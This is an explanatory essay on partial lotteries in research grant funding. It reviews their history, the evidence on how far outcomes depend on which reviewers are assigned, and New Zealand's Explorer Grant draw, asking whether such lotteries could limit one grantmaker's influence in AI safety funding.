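# Partial lotteries in research funding, and whether AI safety funders could use them to limit one grantmaker's influence

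## What is a partial lottery, and what is it meant to correct?

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which research proposals are good enough to fund, and a random draw allocates some or all of the grants among them. Funders also call it partial randomisation, focal randomisation or a modified lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council, a government agency that funds medical research, first used one in 2013, and funders in Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Britain followed. The early schemes mostly gave out small grants for risky ideas.

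Lotteries appeal to people who think expert review is less precise than it appears. One of their complaints is that a single reviewer's preferences can decide who gets funded. That complaint applies especially to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because a few dozen people direct most of its funding.

### How funders usually decide

A researcher writes a proposal that describes the planned work and its cost. Reviewers, usually researchers from the same or a nearby field, read and score it. A panel then ranks the proposals, and the funder pays for them from the top down until the money runs out. That point in the ranking is called the funding line.

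At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, a panel called a study section gives each proposal a priority score. Staff convert the score to a percentile, and the agency funds proposals down to a percentile called the payline (Fang and Casadevall, *Research Funding*, 2016). Only two or three members of a typical study section read any one application closely. The payline was above 50 percent when officials designed the system, but by 2016 it had fallen to around 10 percent at some institutes.

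Other public funders add more reviewers. According to the European Research Council's *Ensuring excellence* (2023), panels of about 15 researchers first assess all the proposals in their field, then send the highest-ranked ones to outside experts, interview the applicants and decide the final ranking. The council, which funds basic research for the European Union, received 6,850 proposals in 2023 and collected 46,351 reviews, nearly seven per proposal.

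Private foundations often don't use a panel. Instead, a grantmaker, usually called a program officer, investigates a proposal, talks to the applicant and perhaps a few outsiders, and then recommends or makes the grant. The grantmaker may not score or rank proposals, in which case there is no funding line.

### Ten proposals and three awards

Suppose a funder has ten proposals, A to J, and money for three. Three reviewers mark each proposal out of ten, and the funder adds up the marks. Under ordinary ranking, A, B and C win funding, and D finishes one point behind C. If one reviewer had given D two more points, D would have been funded instead of C, with no change in the other reviewers' marks.

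A *threshold lottery* gives every proposal that meets a minimum standard the same chance of an award. Suppose a funder sets the minimum at 18 marks, and seven proposals pass this screen, the review step that decides which proposals can enter the draw. Those seven form the lottery pool. If the funder draws three winners, each proposal in the pool has a selection probability of three in seven, which is its chance of an award after the reviews are in and before the draw.

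A *tie-break lottery* uses more of the reviewers' judgment. The funder pays for the best proposals outright, rejects the weakest, and draws only among those too close to rank. Here A scores well above the rest and wins without a draw. B, C, D and E lie within two points of one another, so the funder draws among them for the two remaining awards.

| Proposal | Total marks | Ordinary ranking | Threshold lottery | Tie-break lottery |
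|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| B | 24 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| C | 23 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| D | 22 | 0% | 43% | 50% |
| E | 22 | 0% | 43% | 50% |
| F | 19 | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| G | 18 | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| H | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| I | 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| J | 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the threshold lottery, A is more likely than not to get nothing, even though all three reviewers admired it. The tie-break lottery avoids this, but that is an improvement only if the reviewers' marks show that A is better.

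The two extra points that a reviewer might have given D would change nothing in either lottery, since D is in the pool with or without them. But in the threshold lottery, losing one point would cut G's chance of funding from 43 percent to zero. Reviewers no longer influence which proposals win within the pool, though their scores still determine which side of the pool's edges a proposal falls on.

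### Where the idea came from

People proposed grant lotteries well before anyone ran one. *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation* (Stafford, 2024) begins with a 1998 note in *The Lancet* by Daniel Greenberg, who wanted funders to acknowledge the role of chance in awards and make it official. In 2007, Elise Brezis modelled the idea formally. She assumed that referees cannot tell how valuable an invention will be, so they assign every invention the same value, which is lower than the true average.

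The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to try a partial lottery, according to Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Several of them worked for the council. The council used the lottery for its Explorer Grants, which pay up to NZ$150,000 for early work on ideas that might transform a field and make up about 2 percent of its yearly spending. Three panel members read each application without the applicant's name and vote yes or no. Applications with at least two yes votes enter the pool. Staff then give each one a random number in a spreadsheet and fund them from the smallest number upward until the budget runs out.

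The Health Research Council of New Zealand still awards its Explorer Grants through a threshold lottery. Under its *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), nobody scores or ranks the applications, and a random process picks the winners from those that a majority of assessors found fundable. Seven projects at one university won Explorer Grants in the 2026 round, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026).

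Fang and Casadevall, both microbiologists, brought the proposal to a wider American audience with a newspaper article in April 2014. Physics Today's *Wall Street Journal op-ed advocates lotteries to pick NIH research-grant recipients* (2014) quotes its subheading, "Winning a government grant is already a crapshoot." Their longer case followed in 2016. They wanted the NIH to run a threshold lottery in which, with a payline of 10 percent, the pool would hold the top 20 to 30 percent of applications. Each would have between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance. Unsuccessful applicants could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting their applications, and new researchers could have a separate draw with better odds. Fang and Casadevall cited New Zealand, which was already doing this, as a precedent.

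From 2017 to 2020, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, a private funder independent of the carmaker, used a draw in Experiment!, a scheme that funded bold ideas in the sciences and engineering. Its design fits neither of the two forms neatly. Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues explain in *The experimental research funder's handbook* that a jury first approved a pool of 45 to 85 sound proposals and chose 15 to 20 of them for funding. The foundation then drew the same number from the whole pool, including the jury's choices. If the draw picked a proposal the jury had already chosen, the foundation did not draw another. With 60 proposals in the pool and 15 draws, for example, a proposal the jury had passed over would have had a one-in-four chance of being funded.

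The Swiss National Science Foundation began testing a draw in a fellowship scheme in 2018 and later allowed draws in all its programmes to choose between proposals that its statistical method cannot separate. The Austrian Science Fund began using draws in 2019. Golberg reports in *Arma 2022* that Britain's Natural Environment Research Council and the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, were introducing draws by 2022.

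Lists of funders that use partial lotteries are not always reliable, however. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) and *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) both list the European Research Council among the funders that draw lots above a threshold. The second paper cites an article from the council's own magazine, "Peer review not perfect but still the best system that we have" (*ERC Magazine*, 2023). The magazine presents the article as the view of Ted Hewitt, head of a Canadian research council, on the challenges of peer review and how to improve it, which makes it an odd source for a claim about a European lottery. In *Evaluation of research proposals*, the council's president, Leptin (2024), writes that ranking is entirely up to the panels, and mentions partial randomisation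 only as something the council had looked at and would go on discussing. So as of early 2024 the council had considered a draw, but there is no good evidence that it had run one.

The same two papers also describe the typical scheme differently. In 2025 Goldberg and colleagues wrote that most funders draw lots among all applications above a threshold, and they included the Volkswagen Foundation. A year later they described existing designs as having three tiers, with automatic awards at the top. Neither description fits both New Zealand's scheme, which has no automatic awards, and Volkswagen's, in which a jury chose half the winners.

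In a *donor lottery*, which is different from a partial lottery, donors pool their money and a draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. If ten people put in $10,000 each, each has a one-in-ten chance of directing $100,000, so on average each directs as much money as before. This appeals to donors because careful research is worth the effort for $100,000 and often isn't for $10,000. But the winner's preferences then govern the entire sum, which works against the aim of reducing the influence of individual preferences on a given pot of money.

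### Why funders draw lots

Saving time is the most practical reason to use a partial lottery. Panels can spend hours on proposals that lie near the funding line and hardly differ. Goldberg and colleagues quote the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies research funding, as saying that a draw lets panellists "agree to disagree" and leave the matter to chance. But the Research on Research Institute's *What do research funders think about experimenting with grant allocation?* reports that a draw does not necessarily save applicants or reviewers any time. Funders who had pioneered lotteries expected only "negligible" savings, according to Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021). This isn't very surprising, since somebody still has to read every proposal to decide what goes into the pool.

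Many funders also hope to reduce bias. Golberg distinguishes bias against people, based on their ethnicity, gender or employer, from bias against ideas, where reviewers prefer safe projects to radical ones. The British innovation foundation Nesta complains of both, calling grant funding "a nightmare of unconscious biases, popularity contests, conservative decision-making". A random draw avoids these biases, but the people who choose which applications enter it may still be biased. The philosopher Shaw relates an objection by Carole Lee, Sheridan Grant and Elena Erosheva, who studied review at the NIH, that the draw comes too late because biased reviewers have already sorted the applications into piles.

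Bias against ideas was a large part of the problem with the Volkswagen Foundation's scheme, which was meant to fund unconventional work. Only about 3.6 percent of the 5,051 applications over its lifetime succeeded. The jury of eight to ten people could not cover every subject, and the foundation found the winning topics less varied than it had hoped. It reasoned that a draw would give neglected subjects their share of grants without anyone having to identify them in advance.

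Some advocates care most about candour. They argue that if chance already plays a large part in who wins, funders should admit it, and rejected applicants can then blame bad luck. Bendiscioli and colleagues record the opposing worry that reviewers and funders would lose the trust of politicians and the public by admitting this, and that winners of a draw might be stigmatised.

The remaining aim, and the one that matters for AI safety, is to give any one judge less power. Fang and Casadevall make the argument most directly. An applicant can survive a hostile reviewer when half of all proposals are funded, but when only one in ten is, a single low score is often enough to keep a proposal from being funded. NIH reviewers typically serve for four years, so a few can steer a whole field for a long time. In the example above, nobody would have needed to argue about C and D if there had been money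 for seven awards instead of three.

Funders themselves have said much less about this. Bendiscioli and colleagues collect eight arguments for partial lotteries from the literature, and none concerns the power of individual reviewers. One argument against lotteries does concern power, as some researchers fear that a draw would shift it from scientists to administrators. The Volkswagen Foundation even gave each juror a wildcard, a form of what other funders call a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Jurors used it sparingly, but it gives individuals more power, and the foundation kept it alongside the draw. The existing schemes are therefore an imperfect guide to what a lottery designed to restrain individuals would do.

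It also matters whether such a lottery would restrain random error, prejudice or taste. Suppose one reviewer gave D two points less than the others did. If the reviewer was tired and would have scored it higher the next morning, that is random error, which tends to cancel out over many proposals and reviewers. If the reviewer looked down on D's author for working at an obscure university, that is prejudice, and adding more reviewers may not help because they may well share it. If the reviewer has never thought much of the kind of research D proposes, while colleagues with the same information think it promising, that is taste, a lasting preference for some kinds of work or people beyond what equally informed colleagues would share. Taste doesn't cancel out when the same person judges year after year. Unlike random error and prejudice, it may be right, since a reviewer may be the only one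 to see the worth of a neglected approach. D's total score is 22 in all three cases, so a draw based on that total would treat them the same.

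## How much does a proposal's fate depend on who reviews it?

The most direct way to find out is to give the same proposals to two separate sets of reviewers and count how often their decisions differ. Researchers have seldom done this, because it doubles the reviewing. In the largest such experiment, which used conference papers instead of grant proposals, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, so their decisions partly reflected the papers themselves, but a paper's acceptance still depended heavily on who reviewed it.

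### Judging the same work twice

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published an early test of this in 1981. They took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The foundation had funded half of the proposals in each field. The researchers sent each proposal to about four new reviewers, then ranked the proposals by the old scores and again by the new ones. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Random rankings would have put half of them there. Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

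Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought that counting "reversals" made the disagreement between reviewers sound more dramatic than it was. The old and new average scores had correlations of 0.60 to 0.66, depending on the field, and the count only restated those correlations in a more alarming way. The foundation's staff also read the reviewers' comments, which the count ignored, and they did not normally choose from a set in which exactly half the proposals had already been funded. These are good reasons to distrust the word "reversal", but with correlations of that size, luck could still play a large part in decisions near a funding line.

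In a smaller study of 32 proposals at McGill University's health research centre, Mayo and colleagues (2006) compared an 11-member committee with the usual two reviewers per proposal. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that even the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cut-off between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers had read it.

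The biggest experiments come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that rejects about three-quarters of its submissions. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

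Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 percent, compared with the 35 percent expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 percent. The 23 percent figure slightly understates the disagreement because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27 percent.

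Some of these were close calls. Disagreement falls to 16 percent if we count the committees as agreeing whenever the person in charge of a paper had marked the decision as one that could go the other way. But for 24 papers, each committee's reviewers agreed with one another and the two committees still reached opposite decisions, so an author who saw three matching reviews would have had no reason to suspect that luck was involved.

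Reviewers are unlikely to agree much more about grant proposals than they do about conference papers, because the work in a proposal hasn't been done yet.

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, reanalysed the scores of 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which had funded 620 of them. Each of the council's 45 panels had between 7 and 13 members, and the average of their scores decided the outcome. For a panel of ten, the researchers drew ten scores at random from the ten real ones, so that some members' scores could count more than once and others not at all. They then ranked the proposals again, and repeated the process many times. Of the 620 funded proposals, 59 percent lost in at least some of the repeats. Only 255 proposals, 9 percent of those submitted, won every time, while 61 percent never won.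 The other 788 won in some repeats and lost in others, so they were in effect competing for the remaining 365 awards.

Wang describes this result as what would have happened with a different set of reviewers, which goes further than the method allows, because no other reviewers scored the proposals. The 59 percent is the share of winners that lost in at least one repeat, not the typical winner's chance of losing. The members of each panel had also sat in the same room and heard the same two spokespeople present each proposal, which probably made their scores more alike than those of strangers. Graves and colleagues expected two truly separate panels to differ more than their method showed. They also suggested a tie-break lottery, and in 2011 they knew of no research funder that had tried one.

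### What goes into a score

None of these experiments shows *why* reviewers disagree. For that it helps to split a reviewer's mark into parts:

mark = overall average + quality + leniency + liking + momentary error

Quality is the part of a score that reviewers share. Leniency is how generously a reviewer scores all proposals. Liking is how much more or less a reviewer thinks of this particular proposal than other reviewers do, after adjusting for leniency. Momentary error is the part of the score that would have been different if the same reviewer had scored the proposal on another day.

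Suppose the average mark is 6 and the quality of proposal D, from the earlier example, is worth one extra mark. The reviewer is strict and takes off one mark, likes D's kind of research and adds two, and is tired and takes off one more. D gets a 7, the same mark it would have got for quality alone, but nobody could tell from the 7 that the reviewer's adjustments had cancelled out.

Leniency is the easiest difference between reviewers to measure, since a strict reviewer gives low marks to everything. It does no harm if every reviewer marks every proposal, but it can decide the outcome when different proposals go to different people. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, a 2018 study of US health grants, found something similar. Each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the number of weaknesses they saw into a score, but one reviewer's conversion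 rate had little to do with another's (Hamilton 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a 2008 analysis of 18,959 NIH applications, which found that reviewer bias influenced up to a quarter of funding decisions.

Newer evidence suggests that differences in leniency explain little of the disagreement between reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (*Why do reviewers disagree?*, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews written for four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. When they adjusted each score for how strict or generous the reviewer usually was, disagreement fell by only about 1.5 percent. Cortes and Lawrence found much the same at NeurIPS. They estimated a variance in scores of 1.28 for reviewers' shared view of a paper's quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for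 everything else.

The rest of a score combines the reviewer's liking for the proposal, which reflects lasting taste, with momentary error, such as a mistake made when tired. A funder worried about one person's influence most needs to tell these apart. But in nearly all of these studies each reviewer scored each proposal only once, so a low mark from someone who dislikes a whole field can look the same as one from someone who misread a table. Cortes and Lawrence call the combined figure subjective opinion and say it makes up half of a typical score after adjusting for leniency, but some of that half could be carelessness.

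The main result Hesselberg and colleagues report is that stable reviewer tendencies explain only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, and they conclude that disagreement is "largely application-specific rather than reviewer-driven". The choice of reviewers could still matter more than that figure suggests, because it covers only habits that show up across all of a reviewer's work. A reviewer who is harsh on animal studies and generous to everything else may have an ordinary record overall. They say themselves that this kind of preference would end up in the unexplained remainder, which was 55.2 percent.

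A funder could separate a reviewer's liking for a proposal from momentary error by having reviewers score the same proposals again some months later, after they have forgotten their first marks. Any difference between a reviewer's two marks for a proposal is momentary error. Both marks reflect the proposal's quality and the reviewer's leniency and liking, whereas marks from different reviewers have only quality in common. Liking is therefore the part of a reviewer's agreement with themselves that is left after accounting for quality and for leniency, which is measured in the usual way. A funder could also sort proposals by approach and check whether a reviewer keeps favouring one of them. This check requires records that link each reviewer's scores over time, which often don't exist. At another machine-learning conference, ICLR, the review platform gives reviewers a new alias for every paper,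 so Wang could not follow anyone from one paper to the next.

Even a perfect measure of how much a reviewer likes a proposal would include more than her taste. She may mark a proposal down because she once tried the same method and knows that it fails. Her colleagues would agree if they knew what she knows, so her low score reflects information rather than taste, but the two can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

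### How many reviewers would be enough

Researchers usually summarise agreement with a single number, the reliability of one reviewer, written ρ (rho):

ρ = variance due to quality ÷ total variance of the marks

It equals the correlation to expect between two reviewers' marks for the same proposals. At 1 they agree perfectly, and at 0 one reviewer's mark gives no clue to the other's. Averaging the marks of *r* reviewers keeps the variance due to quality and divides the rest by *r*, so the reliability of the average is

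r × ρ ÷ (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, one reviewer has a reliability of 0.20, three reviewers have 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or 0.43, and five have 0.56. It takes twelve reviewers to reach 0.75, which many researchers treat as good reliability.

At a reliability of 0.43, two trios of reviewers would often fund different proposals. Suppose both trios score the same large set of proposals, their scores follow a bell curve, and each trio funds its top fifth. About 40 percent of one trio's winners would also win with the other, compared with 20 percent by chance.

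In real reviews, ρ is mostly a little higher than 0.2. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) gathered results from earlier studies and added two data sets, from the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs reviews for other organisations. One of the earlier studies, *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012), covered 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund.

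| Funder or reviewing body | Proposals | One reviewer | Average of all reviewers | Reviewers per proposal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 | about 4 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 | about 4 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 | about 3 | Mutz and colleagues; Erosheva and colleagues |
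| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| US National Institutes of Health | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | about 3 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 3 to 5 | Hesselberg and colleagues |

The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75. Few funders could find that many. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH simulation in which the ideal number was four, and even that seemed hard to achieve across the agency.

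A foundation that leaves each decision to one grantmaker corresponds to the top line of the arithmetic, where *r* is one. A grantmaker who spends days on a proposal and talks to the applicant may well be more reliable than a reviewer with forty proposals to read. The Norwegian data support this only modestly, since reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed about 6 percent less than ordinary panel members.

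The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. It counts a prejudice they all share as "quality", so adding more reviewers with that prejudice raises reliability without reducing the prejudice.

Reliability also differs from agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts who assess a set of European Union research fellowships and training grants, and suggests that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. When nearly every proposal earns a high score, reviewers will give similar marks but still have trouble ranking them. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' marks were the closest together of the four, but reliability was the lowest because the proposals all received much the same scores.

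### Close to the funding line

The most pessimistic result in this literature comes from Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 applications and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. They estimated the correlation between different reviewers' scores for the same application at exactly zero. Other writers have since cited the study as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary.

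Erosheva and colleagues replied that the 25 applications were a poor test, since the NIH had eventually funded all of them. Reliability (ρ) compares the differences between proposals with the differences between reviewers, so it must fall when all the proposals are similarly good. If quality has a variance of 1 among all applications, and everything else that affects a mark adds a variance of 4, ρ is 0.2. If the variance of quality among the finalists is only a quarter as large, ρ drops to 0.06, even though the reviewers are just as careful. In the NIH's data, Erosheva and colleagues found a ρ of 0.34 across the full range of applications, but the estimate fell to zero when they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds.

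*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* tested whether pairs of reviewers would put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. So peer review is not completely arbitrary, but a funder that can pay for only one proposal in ten has to choose among the proposals on which reviewers agree least.

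NeurIPS committees also disagreed about which papers were best. In 2021 the two committees chose 29 and 25 of the shared papers for special presentations, but agreed on only three. If the conference had accepted only papers chosen for special presentations, its decisions would have been barely more consistent than a random draw. Accepting more papers would have made its decisions more consistent. If each committee had also accepted the rejected papers that its area chairs considered borderline, it would have rejected about 43 percent of the other's choices instead of 51 percent.

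Erosheva and colleagues point out that the NIH asks reviewers to score each application against every application it might receive. Reviewers who focus on separating poor applications from decent ones may not have much energy left for separating good ones from excellent ones. A second group of reviewers who saw only the finalists and compared them directly might agree more, though Erosheva and colleagues present this as something to test.

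When reviewers disagree about proposals near the funding line, the proposals may be almost equally good, in which case it hardly matters which of them wins. Or they may differ a lot in ways that nobody can see from a written proposal. Finding out which is true requires evidence on how the funded work turned out, as well as reviewers' scores.

### What happens when reviewers talk

Most panels discuss proposals before they settle the final scores. Discussion might help, since a reviewer who has spotted a fatal flaw can tell the others.

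In Finland in 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both assessed the same 65 health research proposals. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) reports that after discussion the two panels had a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the individual reviewers' scores also gave 0.23, so the discussions had not made the panels more consistent with each other.

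Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, ran four mock NIH panels. All 42 reviewers had won NIH grants, and most who answered a survey said the meetings closely resembled real ones. Three assigned reviewers on each panel scored an application in advance, discussed it with the rest of the panel, and scored it again. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After discussion, agreement among the assigned reviewers *within* a panel rose from 0.09 to 0.55, but agreement *between* panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10, and then to −0.05 once the other panel members had voted.

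One application, under the pseudonym Molloy, shows how this can happen. Two of the panels gave it the same average score before their meetings, 3.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). At one panel's meeting, the three assigned reviewers each said they would give it a 4. The chair said that the concerns they had raised were serious and that 4 was a very good score. All three then changed their scores to 5. That panel's final score was 50, on a scale from 10 to 90. The other panel's was 30, and a third panel rejected the application without discussing it.

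The fall in agreement between panels may be a fluke, since it comes from only four panels and a few dozen scores. In the much larger 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was nearly the same before discussion (0.575) as after (0.586). Together, the three experiments suggest that discussion makes reviewers within a group agree more without bringing their decisions closer to those another group would make.

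The 2014 NeurIPS data fit that pattern. Cortes and Lawrence's estimates imply a reliability of about 0.50 for one reviewer after adjusting for leniency, and they compare this with the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' scores. But each committee's score was an average over three or more reviewers, for which the formula predicts a correlation of at least 0.75, well above the actual 0.55. Reviewers seem to have agreed with their own committee much more than with the other one, and the most likely reason is that they talked to one another.

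Separate panels don't move closer together after discussing the same proposals, as they should if discussion mainly pooled knowledge. At least some of the agreement within a panel must therefore come from reviewers giving way to one another. Graves and colleagues mention a journalist who watched an American Cancer Society panel and described a "cheerleader" effect, in which one or two reviewers could change the preferences of the rest. The NIH's rules encourage this a little, because panel members who were not assigned an application are supposed to score it within the range that the assigned reviewers announce, unless they speak up.

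A panel of twelve is not necessarily twelve times harder for one person to sway, because members can persuade each other in discussion. Wang cites a 2015 study by Carpenter and colleagues in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. For an application close to the line, a persuasive member can matter as much as an extra reviewer.

### When disagreement is useful

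Harnad's main complaint about the 1981 study was that it equated disagreement with randomness. Two good scientists can read the same proposal carefully and reach different conclusions because they know different things or disagree about where the field should go. A statistician may see that the sample is too small, while a biologist sees that the effect would be too important to miss. Funders often choose reviewers with different backgrounds for this reason, and low agreement is one result.

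The Norwegian results support Harnad. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that specialists in an applicant's own subject would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15 percent more. They may notice more things to argue about, although funders may also send them the most difficult proposals.

In one round of Swiss proposals, Wang found that 53 of the 239 that failed had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. Some of those reviewers may have known something their colleagues did not, and others may just have liked the topic.

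Reviewers can also agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they list. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes anyway, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because then no type of paper is rejected every time. An applicant whom one panel misjudges may succeed with the next.

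That protection disappears when the same person judges every proposal in a field. A grantmaker with strong, settled views might give a proposal the same answer in March and in October, and so look consistent. But ρ measures agreement between different judges, so a funder can't estimate it without asking a second judge.

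## What have the New Zealand and British lotteries done?

In New Zealand, panels reject most applications before the draw, so the draw has had little effect on who gets funded. It has much more effect in Britain, where applications have roughly doubled since the draw began in 2022. Ethnic minority researchers now win a larger share of the British grants, and much of that rise comes from more of them applying. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because it can't yet judge the research funded through the draw.

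### From application to award in New Zealand

An application for an Explorer Grant runs to about six pages and may not name the applicant or the applicant's employer. Three reviewers from a committee of about a dozen vote on it, using three criteria set by the Health Research Council of New Zealand's rules for 2026. The research must be potentially transformative, meaning it could overturn an existing theory or open a new field. It must also be viable in the time allowed and likely to advance Māori health. Reviewers should expect a transformative idea to be untested and have little supporting data, and they should reject research that is only the next step in existing work.

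Anonymity protects applicants from prejudice about who they are, but not from a reviewer's taste in research, since reviewers can still see the topic and method. Several applicants also told Liu and colleagues that in a country as small as New Zealand, a specialist can often guess who wrote a proposal despite the anonymity. Reviewers who think they recognise an applicant are supposed to step aside.

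The Health Research Council of New Zealand changed its screen for 2026. Under its *2025 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2024), an application went straight into the pool only if all three reviewers approved it on every criterion. The committee met to discuss most of the split decisions and then voted again, and any member could "rescue" another application for discussion. In 2026 the committee did not meet. An application entered the pool if it won a majority in an online vote, and was otherwise excluded.

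This takes some influence away from individuals. A forceful member can no longer sway colleagues, as a chair did in one of the mock NIH panels, but a member who sees promise that the other two have missed can't argue for it either.

The new wording also leaves a small ambiguity. The 2026 rules ask for majority agreement that an application meets "all three score criteria", which could mean a majority on each criterion separately, as in the 2025 rules, or a majority of reviewers who each think the application meets all three. Suppose one reviewer doubts that an application is transformative, a second doubts that it is viable, and the third doubts that it will advance Māori health. This application could have passed under the 2025 rules, because each criterion has two votes out of three, but it would fail under the second reading of the 2026 rules, because no reviewer thinks it meets all three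 criteria.

The council's governing body must still approve the result of the draw, and under the 2026 rules it can consider government priorities and the balance of the portfolio. For that round it also said it would favour work with a route to commercial use or a benefit to healthcare delivery, among other things. A few people could therefore overrule the draw in principle, though there is no sign that they have.

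The scheme is still small. Its 2025 round funded 15 grants worth NZ$2.25 million in total, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *NZ researchers awarded $71.4M to tackle pressing health issues*. That is about 1.8 percent of the NZ$127.8 million reported in the council's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), close to the 2 percent that Liu and colleagues gave for the scheme's early years. The 2026 round was at least as large, since the University of Otago won eight grants and the University of Auckland seven, almost certainly at the full NZ$150,000 each.

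The scheme's long-term future is less certain. The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Research Investment Plan 2026/27* (2026) provides for 10 to 12 Explorer Grants in the 2027 round. Ideas can come from any field because the council's five research priorities won't apply to that round, though funding decisions will still follow the principles of the government's Science Investment Plan. But the government has decided in principle to abolish the council. A new body, Research Funding New Zealand, would take over its funding decisions, probably by the end of 2028. The council's plan contains no commitment to keep the draw.

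### How much the draw decided

Liu and colleagues published the results of the first seven rounds.

| Year | Applications | Rejected by a panel | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| All years | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

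Panels rejected 78 percent of the applications. Of the 338 that weren't funded, only 30 lost in the draw, nearly half of them in the first year. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every application that passed the panels, so it didn't need a draw.

New Zealand's scheme is the usual precedent for grant lotteries, but in most of these years it was closer to an ordinary review with a yes-or-no vote. An applicant's chances still depended mainly on the opinions of three people. When two of them disagreed, the third decided whether the application had a good chance of funding or none. We therefore can't learn much from the scheme about what happens when a funder leaves most of the choice to chance.

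### What applicants thought of it

The council emailed a survey to all 325 people who had applied from 2013 to 2019, and 126 (39 percent) answered. Liu and colleagues found that 63 percent of those who answered thought a draw was an acceptable way to award Explorer Grants, while 25 percent did not and the rest were unsure. Only 40 percent favoured using draws for other kinds of grant, and 37 percent were against it. Ten people proposed versions of a tie-break lottery, in which the outstanding applications would be funded first and a draw held among the rest.

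Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, who knew their results, 78 percent of winners found the draw acceptable, compared with 44 percent of those whom a panel had rejected. Only five people who had lost the draw itself replied. Three accepted it for Explorer Grants, and none wanted it for other grants.

The gap between winners and losers is a little odd, because three reviewers had turned down the people in the 44 percent group, and their applications never entered the draw. These applicants may simply have been unhappy with the whole scheme.

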